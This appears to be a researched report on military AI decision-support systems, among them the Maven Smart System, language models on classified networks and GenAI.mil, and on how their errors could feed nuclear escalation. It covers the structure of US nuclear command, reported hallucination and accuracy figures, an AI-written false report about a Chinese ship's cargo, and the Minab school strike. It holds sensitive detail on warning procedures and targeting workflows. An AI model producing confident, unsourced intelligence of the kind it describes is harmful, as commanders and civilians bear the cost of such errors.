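# Present-day AI in military decision support and the risk of nuclear escalation

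## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI can enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide, and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in June 2025 that all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence (AI). *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) says that the AI already in military use consists mainly of decision-support systems, which gather, sort or interpret information, or propose actions, for a person who decides. Can such systems help to cause a nuclear war even if they never have the authority to launch?

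This report covers AI systems that companies and militaries have already built. Its arguments don't assume more capable systems or systems with their own aims. Escalation can begin with a wrong or misleading output if people act on it and a rival reacts to what they do. How far the effects of such an error could spread depends on how leaders make nuclear decisions.

### From the first alarm to the launch crews

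The United States publishes enough about its nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) for an outsider to trace how the system works from end to end. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and phone lines, that were added piecemeal from the 1950s onward.

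If a country fired missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would be the first to detect them, by the heat of their exhaust, within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland would then pick up the missiles and track them as they coasted through space.

Warning officers then have to judge whether the event is real. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, divides this work into four steps. Sensors detect and report an event (surveillance). Staff combine the reports with intelligence on anything potentially hostile (correlation). They check the automated displays by calling the sensor sites (warning). Finally, a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress (assessment). The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace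 defence command, does this for North America. The commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, validates the warning for the rest of the world.

The officers look for two independent sources that rely on different physics, typically infrared and radar, because whatever fools an infrared sensor is unlikely to fool a radar at the same moment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official name for this practice, "dual phenomenology".

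The assessment goes by emergency conference call to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the president's chief military adviser. A separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority describes the next steps. The advisers tell the president what they know about the attack and explain the options. A military aide who is always close to the president carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these plans or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM for another option. To order a launch, the president proves his identity with codes from a card and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM.

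Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council decision, which the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024. Officers need not obey an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

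STRATCOM sends the decision as coded orders, called emergency action messages, to crews in missile silos, bombers and submarines, who carry them out. Aircraft can relay the messages if an attack has destroyed the command centres on the ground. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) explains the rule behind the whole design, which specialists call "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. These requirements conflict, because every extra check against a mistaken launch could also block a real order.

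If missiles are already in the air, all of this has to happen within half an hour at most. The president may then have to decide whether to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. (American writers also use "launch under attack", sometimes as a synonym and sometimes for a slightly later launch.) The president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike.

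A nuclear decision can also begin without a warning of attack. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a president who was losing a conventional war could consider using them over days or weeks. The process would then start from intelligence reports, assessments of the enemy's intentions and forecasts of the fighting, which military staffs now prepare with the help of AI.

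Nuclear command systems differ between countries. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, note that Russia, like the United States, has a vast Cold War system under a single decision-maker. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware, so it can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan leave the decision to collective bodies led by their prime ministers, and have few command hubs, all close to the political centre. The American chain therefore illustrates the kinds of steps involved, but it is a poor guide to how many checks a false report would face in Pakistan or China.

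### The five functions of nuclear command

US doctrine sorts all this activity into five functions. The definitions below follow *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Most of the possible uses of AI listed below come from Saltini and colleagues.

| Function | What it covers | What AI could do |
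|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces | Track the readiness of weapons and units |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for nuclear use | Generate and rank strike options as intelligence changes |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Recognise launches, combine sensor reports, flag unusual activity |
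| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about nuclear use | Forecast how a crisis may develop and recommend courses of action |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons | Keep messages moving through damaged or jammed networks |

So AI could serve all five functions, though not equally. Saltini and colleagues expect it to be used mainly in warning and decision support, and secondarily in targeting. In the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, the function once called "planning" became "adaptive nuclear planning", according to Hays's list. Saltini and colleagues interpret the new word as a step away from fixed war plans and towards software that keeps revising the options during a crisis.

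Nuclear command has long used automation. Software already characterises possible threats from raw sensor data, reports on the state of the forces, displays options to commanders and, once a person has decided, helps to compose the emergency message. None of these programs decides whether to launch. AI would change how much interpretation software does before a person sees the information.

Keeping a human in the loop, the usual reassurance, means that a person must approve an action before it happens. The American chain contains several such people, from the NORAD commander to the launch crews, but their approval guards only against errors they can notice. A president who is told that an attack is under way cannot independently check the claim and relies on the work of everyone further down the chain. The posture review did extend its promise of a human in the loop to actions critical to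 "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. It is unclear how far back that promise reaches. It certainly covers the warning officer, but perhaps not the analyst who wrote a background paper three days earlier.

### A direct and an indirect route

On the direct route, AI works inside NC3. It might process the satellite feed, help NORAD assess an alarm, or prepare the options presented to the president. An error here would occur very close to the decision. AI could also have benefits. Messmer points out that faster pattern recognition in early warning might give leaders more time to think, and Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help distinguish real threats from false ones.

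It is unclear how far this has gone, and experts disagree. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration is already under way. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Shanahan's claim about intentions seems too strong. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, had told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and had spoken of opportunities to adopt it in the nuclear systems architecture. Saltini and colleagues, for their part, rely partly on agreements that let US nuclear weapons laboratories work with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but those agreements concern research and risk evaluation rather than working tools in warning centres. The public record suggests that the United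 States plans to use AI in NC3 and has not disclosed how much of it is in place.

AI can influence nuclear decisions indirectly, through conventional forces. Suppose an image-recognition program wrongly labels a column of trucks as mobile missile launchers. An analyst puts the finding into a report, a second program summarizes that report along with forty others, and a staff officer cites the summary when arguing for a higher state of alert. The government raises the alert, and its rival notices and disperses its own missiles. No AI has been connected to a launch system, but both governments are closer to a nuclear decision, and each has real evidence that the other is preparing for something.

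Shanahan takes this route very seriously because nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events. A warning officer knows which machines feed the display, but a cabinet member reading an intelligence summary may not know which sentences began as a model's output. Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to assessments that support nuclear options.

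The two routes are hard to separate in practice because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. SIPRI gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks and can also trigger missile defences. Some warning radars also serve missile defence. An AI tool that an air force buys for a conventional purpose can therefore end up supplying data to a nuclear system or threatening one.

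SIPRI also lists autonomy in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons as a use of AI. The usual example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate on its own once deployed. Such autonomy raises worries about controlling a weapon after it has left port, but it has little to do with how leaders decide.

### The kinds of AI involved

Image and signal recognition is the most established use of AI in this area. Older warning software follows written rules, such as raising an alert when a heat signature passes a set threshold. The same input always yields the same result, and an engineer can look up why. Developers train a neural network on many labelled examples instead of writing rules, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It can then label new images or signals. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, applies this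 technique to surveillance imagery. Messmer notes that it is difficult to find out why a network gave a particular answer. There is also very little data from nuclear crises to train on, so a network that performs well on peacetime activity may misread the unusual movements of forces in a crisis.

Data fusion combines reports from several sources into a single picture. If a satellite detects a hot plume and a radar detects an object rising from the same place, fusion software links the two into one track, estimates where it is heading, and discards detections that match nothing else. AI could do this faster and with more kinds of data, but it could also weaken the protection that dual phenomenology gives. Suppose, for illustration, that the infrared and radar systems each give a false alarm in one case out of a thousand, independently. Both would be wrong together in one case out of a million.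 If a fusion model between the sensors and the officers wrongly produced a matching track in one case out of ten thousand, the officers would see false agreement between the two sources about a hundred times as often. The danger depends on the design, and disappears if officers can still consult each sensor separately and have time to do so.

Large language models are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions, summarise documents and draft new ones. They produce an answer by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next, and they sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present a false statement as fact. Shanahan argues that they may pose the more immediate and more underestimated nuclear risk, because staff can use them for almost any office task and wider adoption is coming anyway. Shanahan judged the models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence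 analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. Newer models are better, so that judgment may be out of date. Shanahan also observes that states have used nuclear weapons in war only twice and have seriously considered it in relatively few crises, so even newer, more capable models have almost no real cases to learn from.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

SIPRI defines nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict growing past some critical threshold until it ends in nuclear use. This can happen in different ways, and AI affects each differently.

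Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. A government losing a conventional war might fire a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance. AI advice could contribute to such a decision by making the enemy seem weaker than it is, or the situation more desperate.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other side. SIPRI describes a state that uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system, intending only to hamper the enemy's conventional forces. But the system also supports the enemy's nuclear weapons, so the enemy responds as though its deterrent were under attack. This can happen even if the AI works perfectly, because the mistake is in the attackers' understanding of their target.

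Accidental escalation starts from a malfunction, a false report or an unauthorised act. For example, a faulty warning system reports incoming missiles, and a leader retaliates against an attack that never took place. The leader gives a considered order through the proper channels, with a human in the loop at every stage, but the escalation is still accidental because the report that prompted it was false. Such a report could come directly from a warning centre or from an intelligence summary in which trucks were misidentified as mobile launchers.

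## What militaries now use AI for

The best-documented military decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which American forces relied on throughout their 2026 air war against Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition program. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

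*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, intelligence agencies and NATO allies among Maven's users. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which would make it roughly 80,000 by May 2026.

### From sensor to strike

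Maven takes in drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since. Analysts used to collect this material from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

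Image-recognition models then search the pictures and put a yellow box around anything that might be a target. The software could mislabel a truck as a missile launcher at this step. Analysts are supposed to check the labels, and the interface lets them confirm or correct each one quickly. Maven puts the detections on one map with other intelligence, the positions of friendly forces and what is known about civilians nearby.

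When a user selects one of the detected targets, an algorithm proposes a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drone or satellite feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

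Maven, as CSIS describes it, does not fire weapons by itself. People check labels, choose targets and order strikes, but they start from what the software has picked out. An officer choosing among three ranked options may never learn that a fourth existed, and an analyst who reviews the software's yellow boxes all day may not look at the rest of the image.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a real war, and CSIS gives no error rates for either.

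### Where language models came in

In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Claude then ran Maven's language functions until the Pentagon removed it in 2026. Staff could ask the system questions in ordinary English, search documents they had uploaded, and build assistants for routine tasks. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can also go through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026).

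Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyses US satellite imagery, described a more ambitious use to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book CSIS draws on. He said language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and can find patterns over time in thousands of image detections. These outputs are harder to check than a yellow box drawn on an image, which an analyst can compare with the picture underneath. No picture shows whether a government is preparing to attack or only wants to look as if it is, and the outcome of a nuclear crisis depends largely on such judgments.

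An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS reports no measurements to support either number.

The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) gives the most specific account of Claude's role in a war. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. The command declined to say which systems it was using against Iran.

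### Scale and speed in the Iran war

The number of targets is fairly well established. US Central Command counted 1,000 on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to the website Vision of Humanity. Stanley also gave a total of 13,000, over 38 days, or about 340 a day. That average is consistent with a CSIS estimate, cited by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

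It is much less clear how much of this pace was due to AI. The claim that AI was responsible comes from a Washington Post report. The passage in OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* describes Maven as the tool the military used "in order to strike" 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, cites the Post as reporting that Maven and Claude suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, and that one source said they had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations". CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

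These totals count targets that US forces struck. They don't show how many of those targets Maven first suggested, or how many of its suggestions officers rejected. US forces had been massing in the region before the war, so planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance and checked them without time pressure. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed. A strike on the first day killed at least 175 people at a school, reportedly because of outdated intelligence.

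Usage figures that the Pentagon gave to Breaking Defense are better evidence that staff turned to AI under pressure. Use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89 percent from one month to the next. Peak daily use measured in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, rose by 4,425 percent, or about 45-fold, and at one point reached some 20 billion tokens a day. If Maven had 80,000 users, that is 250,000 tokens per user, which Breaking Defense gives as the upper end for a civilian who uses AI all day to write code. The much steeper rise in tokens suggests that use of Maven's language functions grew far faster than use of the rest of the system, but the figures don't measure how often an answer changed a commander's mind.

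Stanley defended the system by saying that people and machines both make mistakes and can catch each other's. This may well be right when there is time to check. On the first day, US forces struck a target about every 86 seconds on average. Many teams were working in parallel, so no single officer had to decide that fast, but the pace gives little reason to think they deliberated long over each target.

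### The January 2026 strategy and the spread of chatbots

The Pentagon had decided before the war to adopt AI faster and in more places. In a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The memorandum sets up seven priority projects. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. Another project is meant to speed up AI-based combat simulation. A third, Project Grant, is supposed to turn deterrence from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure", which the memorandum does not explain further. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it refers to classified annexes.

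Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued the memorandum, openly accepted a trade-off between speed and reliability: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Under the memorandum, new models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and the memorandum includes testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers". By August, according to the New York Times article *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Pentagon had put a version of Google's Gemini into service four days after its commercial release, which left very little time to learn how it fails at military work.

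The memorandum also promised leading AI models to all three million civilian and military staff "at all classification levels". Staff get access through GenAI.mil, a website that opened in December 2025 with Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported around the start of September that ChatGPT and Grok were joining it and that it had 1.7 million users. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop (2026). His figure is probably too high, because the Department of War announced the same month that 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once in its first six months.

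GenAI.mil at first handled only unclassified material, including sensitive documents. In May the Pentagon announced versions for classified networks, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. It is unclear how many people can use them yet. Most staff presumably ask these chatbots for help with emails, regulations and spreadsheets, which has nothing to do with escalation. Shanahan's worry about undisclosed AI text applies to the smaller number who write intelligence summaries or planning papers.

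Different offices also work with different tools. The department already used several chatbots when GenAI.mil arrived, and some staff complained that the older ones were better. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the Pentagon's wider effort to link sensors and commanders, of which Maven is now a core part. According to CSIS's summary, the GAO found that the services were duplicating each other's work, data rules were restrictive, and staff knew too little about what others had learned from experiments. Safety standards could easily diverge too, since a board can waive rules for one project and keep them for another. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. TNW's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* points out that the Pentagon has published no error rates or other assessment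 of the quality of GenAI.mil's answers.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memorandum required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which led to a break with Anthropic. The company's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in February 2026 it refused to drop those limits. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts its products out of defence work. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude in an attack on Iran within hours of Trump's order.

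Pentagon officials said in August that they had stopped using Claude in Maven and moved nearly all the other affected systems to competing models. But the National Security Agency was still testing Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws.

Two courts have reached different conclusions in cases that concern different legal rules. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that a federal judge in California found over the summer that the Pentagon acted illegally in punishing the company, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear its case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects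 the court to grant it.

The outcome of the dispute will not settle whether language models should support military decisions. Anthropic never objected to that use, and Claude was helping to identify targets during the dispute. The change of supplier may matter more in practice, because different models make different mistakes, and what officers learned about Claude's weak points may not apply to its replacements.

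### Other nuclear-armed states

Israel, which has never acknowledged its nuclear arsenal, has used AI to select targets in war. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, names two systems, Lavender and Gospel, which process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage.

China clearly wants military AI, but there is little evidence of what its forces use. In 2020 it made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technologies, an official part of its plan to modernise the People's Liberation Army by 2035. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically. Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security agencies on request, so the army could probably get whatever AI civilian developers have.

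Commercial products offer further clues about how militaries use AI. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, an April 2026 Washington Post article carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes MizarVision, a Hangzhou company that uses AI to find American ships, aircraft and missile defences in satellite images and public tracking data. The company holds a certificate required to supply the Chinese army, but it does not publish a customer list. American officials and analysts disagree about how capable such companies are. Some point out that the US operation to capture Venezuela's president surprised Beijing, although MizarVision says it tracked the build-up for months.

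In *AI on the battlefield*, Desmarais quotes two researchers, Giorgos Verdi and Heidy Khlaaf, who say that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military in any way. This goes too far if research and procurement count, but they are right that no outsider has documented a Chinese equivalent of Maven in service. It is reasonable to infer that one exists or is being developed, given China's policy, its money, and its AI models, which US experts put about six months behind America's.

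There is even less evidence about Russia's military AI. Verdi considers Russia's and North Korea's AI less sophisticated than China's but gives no details. Russia has been at war since 2022 with Ukraine, which uses Palantir's software to find Russian troops, so Russia has probably built something comparable, though this is also a guess based on circumstances.

Britain and France belong to NATO, which uses Maven, so their officers in allied headquarters probably see its output. This does not show how either country plans for its own nuclear forces. Britain in 2022 and India in 2024 published principles for military AI, which are evidence of interest more than of use. There is even less evidence for Pakistan. The argument that today's AI could worsen a nuclear crisis is therefore best supported for crises that involve the United States. For a clash between India and Pakistan, the argument depends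 mostly on what those governments may have adopted without announcing it.

### AI and the nuclear forces themselves

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp (June 2026) judge that AI for nuclear operations "is clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They do see some progress on nuclear uses, such as protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) against cyberattack.

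The New York Times article mentions spending on AI tests of whether hostile AI systems could crack nuclear codes. Desmarais notes that a 2025 budget law provides $115 million to speed up "nuclear national security missions" with AI, a phrase broad enough to cover warhead research.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* states that simpler forms of AI already work in parts of NC3, including early-warning sensors, and that decision-support tools may follow as confidence grows. Some of the disagreement over how far integration has gone is probably about what counts as AI. For example, writers differ on whether a program that picks a missile's heat signature out of background noise is AI or ordinary signal processing. None of these sources describes a language model in use in a warning centre.

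US Strategic Command has since sounded keener on AI than Scharre and Depp's summary suggests. Admiral Richard Correll, who took over the command in December 2025, told its annual symposium in August 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising the nuclear forces and NC3 (Salem 2026, *STRATCOM*). GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* lists the uses he described at an intelligence conference in Tampa the same month: flagging signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, giving leaders earlier warning, and providing decision-support tools and wargames that quickly model possible missions. Correll said AI would not replace people in key decisions. He also said the country was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into service, so most of these uses seem to be plans.

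In Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026), Admiral Correll warns that adversaries could use advanced AI to support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". A Chinese or Russian commander could say the same of Maven, which speeds up targeting for the United States.

Even if nuclear operations remain among the last parts of the military to adopt AI, the people who run them already depend on organisations that are adopting it early. Strategic Command relies on the Defense Intelligence Agency for much of its information about other countries, and intelligence analysis is one of the areas where the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest. CSIS counts the Joint Staff among Maven's users. The Joint Staff works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who would be on the emergency call with the president if an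 attack seemed to be under way.

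## How wrong intelligence reaches commanders

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which provides much of Strategic Command's information about other countries, reportedly also supplied the outdated information behind a US missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. That spring, American military aircraft took off for an operation against a Chinese ship because an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. Nothing published suggests that an enemy tampered with the data in either case. Such errors happen without deliberate deception, though deception can make them more likely.

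### How often models guess

A language model asked who owns an obscure freighter may give the real owner or an invented one, in equally confident wording. Developers try to train models to respond "I don't know" when they lack the answer, with very uneven results.

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures the problem with a factual quiz called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, and calls this share the hallucination rate. In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). In October, it had reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*).

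A rate of 59 percent means that a model guesses on 59 percent of the questions it can't answer correctly, not that 59 percent of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. If one guesses on 59 percent of the remaining 30, it gives about 18 wrong answers, or about a fifth of all its answers. If the other guesses on 4 percent, it gives about one wrong answer. Analysts using equally knowledgeable models from different suppliers could therefore get very different amounts of false information.

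None of these scores gives an error rate for intelligence work. The quiz tests what a model remembers, whereas an analyst usually gives it documents to read, so it should invent facts less often. But reading several documents together requires inference, and a model that recalls facts well may still draw a bad conclusion from a cargo list. Quiz questions also have known answers, while often nobody can look up what a foreign government is hiding, so "unknown" is the right reply more often and a wrong reply may go unnoticed for months. Military versions of a model may also run with different instructions, search tools and data from the version the firm tested. A high rate is still a bad sign, because analysts need to know when their evidence can't answer a question.

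Some older figures do come from military material, though they concern image recognition. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. The general who described the result blamed unsuitable training data. Both systems have probably improved or gone out of use since, but the second result shows that a program's stated confidence can be a very poor guide to its accuracy when conditions differ from those in its training.

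### Old records and lost sources

A database entry can be true when it is written and false five years later. A program that retrieves the outdated entry is working as designed, so testing the program will not reveal the error. On Maven's map, an old entry can look just like a new one unless the designers display its date.

Merging sources also causes a loss of provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from and how far to trust it. Suppose a ship's manifest lists aluminium tubes, an intercepted phone call mentions a buyer with links to Iran's military, and a website explains that centrifuges for enriching uranium can contain such tubes. All of this may be true, but a model asked about the cargo could combine them into the claim that the ship is carrying centrifuge parts for Iran. A reader of that claim can't tell that the tubes have many other uses, that the call may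 have been about another shipment, or that the link to centrifuges came from a website.

If an analyst has a model rewrite a chatbot's answer as a standard report, it looks as if a team spent days checking it. A second office may then repeat the claim in its own summary. The commander now has two reports that agree and may take them for independent confirmation, although both are based on the same chatbot answer.

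Some intelligence officers were careless about their sources long before AI. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says that bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing much less of where the data came from. Users may not compensate by checking more carefully. Defense One (2026) cites research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results, a form of automation bias.

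### The report on a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe how a false intelligence report produced using AI nearly led to a clash with China. CNN published the story, which relies on four anonymous sources, on 18 September 2026. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that neither the Pentagon nor the regional special operations command involved answered CNN's questions.

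According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command entered raw intelligence about the Chinese ship's manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined it with open sources and with classified signals intelligence from government databases. Its answer was that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

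The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. The report then circulated across the US military during its war with Iran. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

All four sources told CNN that the military had begun planning to intercept the ship, according to the excerpt of CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said that military planes were already in the air. Officials called off the operation just before it was due to start, after they looked harder at the intelligence report and found that the analyst had used AI to write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

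Accounts differ on how the error came to light. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery, but this looks like a misreading of CNN, which said that officials examined a report the analyst had written. Keating points out that CNN does not explain how anyone found the mistake. This is the most important gap in the story, because it leaves open whether the ship escaped a boarding through a routine review, which could also catch the next error, or only because one officer happened to have doubts.

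The real cargo and the chatbot involved are also unknown. Menon (2026) notes in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* that the chatbot could have been a commercial product or a government system. The difference may not be large, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily fundamentally different from commercial ones.

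The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, which is plausible but goes beyond what CNN established. The model may have invented the nuclear link, misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest, or drawn too strong a conclusion from a few accurate details, as in the example of the tubes. A model that guesses less would help most with invented claims. To catch an overconfident inference, the analyst would need to see which source supported each part of the answer and have taken the time to check.

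One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The second phrase is the source's judgement and is probably too strong. On 19 April US forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship that had reportedly sailed from China. President Trump said it held "a gift from China", according to AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026), and Beijing responded with denials. In 1999 American bombs killed three people in China's embassy in Belgrade after US planners relied on outdated databases, but the two countries did not go to war.

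Boarding a Chinese ship would still have been more dangerous than the April seizure, because Chinese sailors could have resisted or died. China might also have sent warships to protect other vessels. If the accusation was false, China would have known it and could easily have concluded that the United States had invented a pretext. Several more decisions would have had to go wrong before the two countries went to war, and more still before either considered nuclear weapons. But the AI error had already led the United States from a cargo list to armed preparations against a nuclear power.

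### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 180. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Air Force Times gives at least 168, and Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* gives 175 to 180. Most of the victims were children, probably more than 120.

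The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media, so anyone who searched for it could have found it.

An American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The analyst did so in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, and the warning never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The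 New York Times found that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

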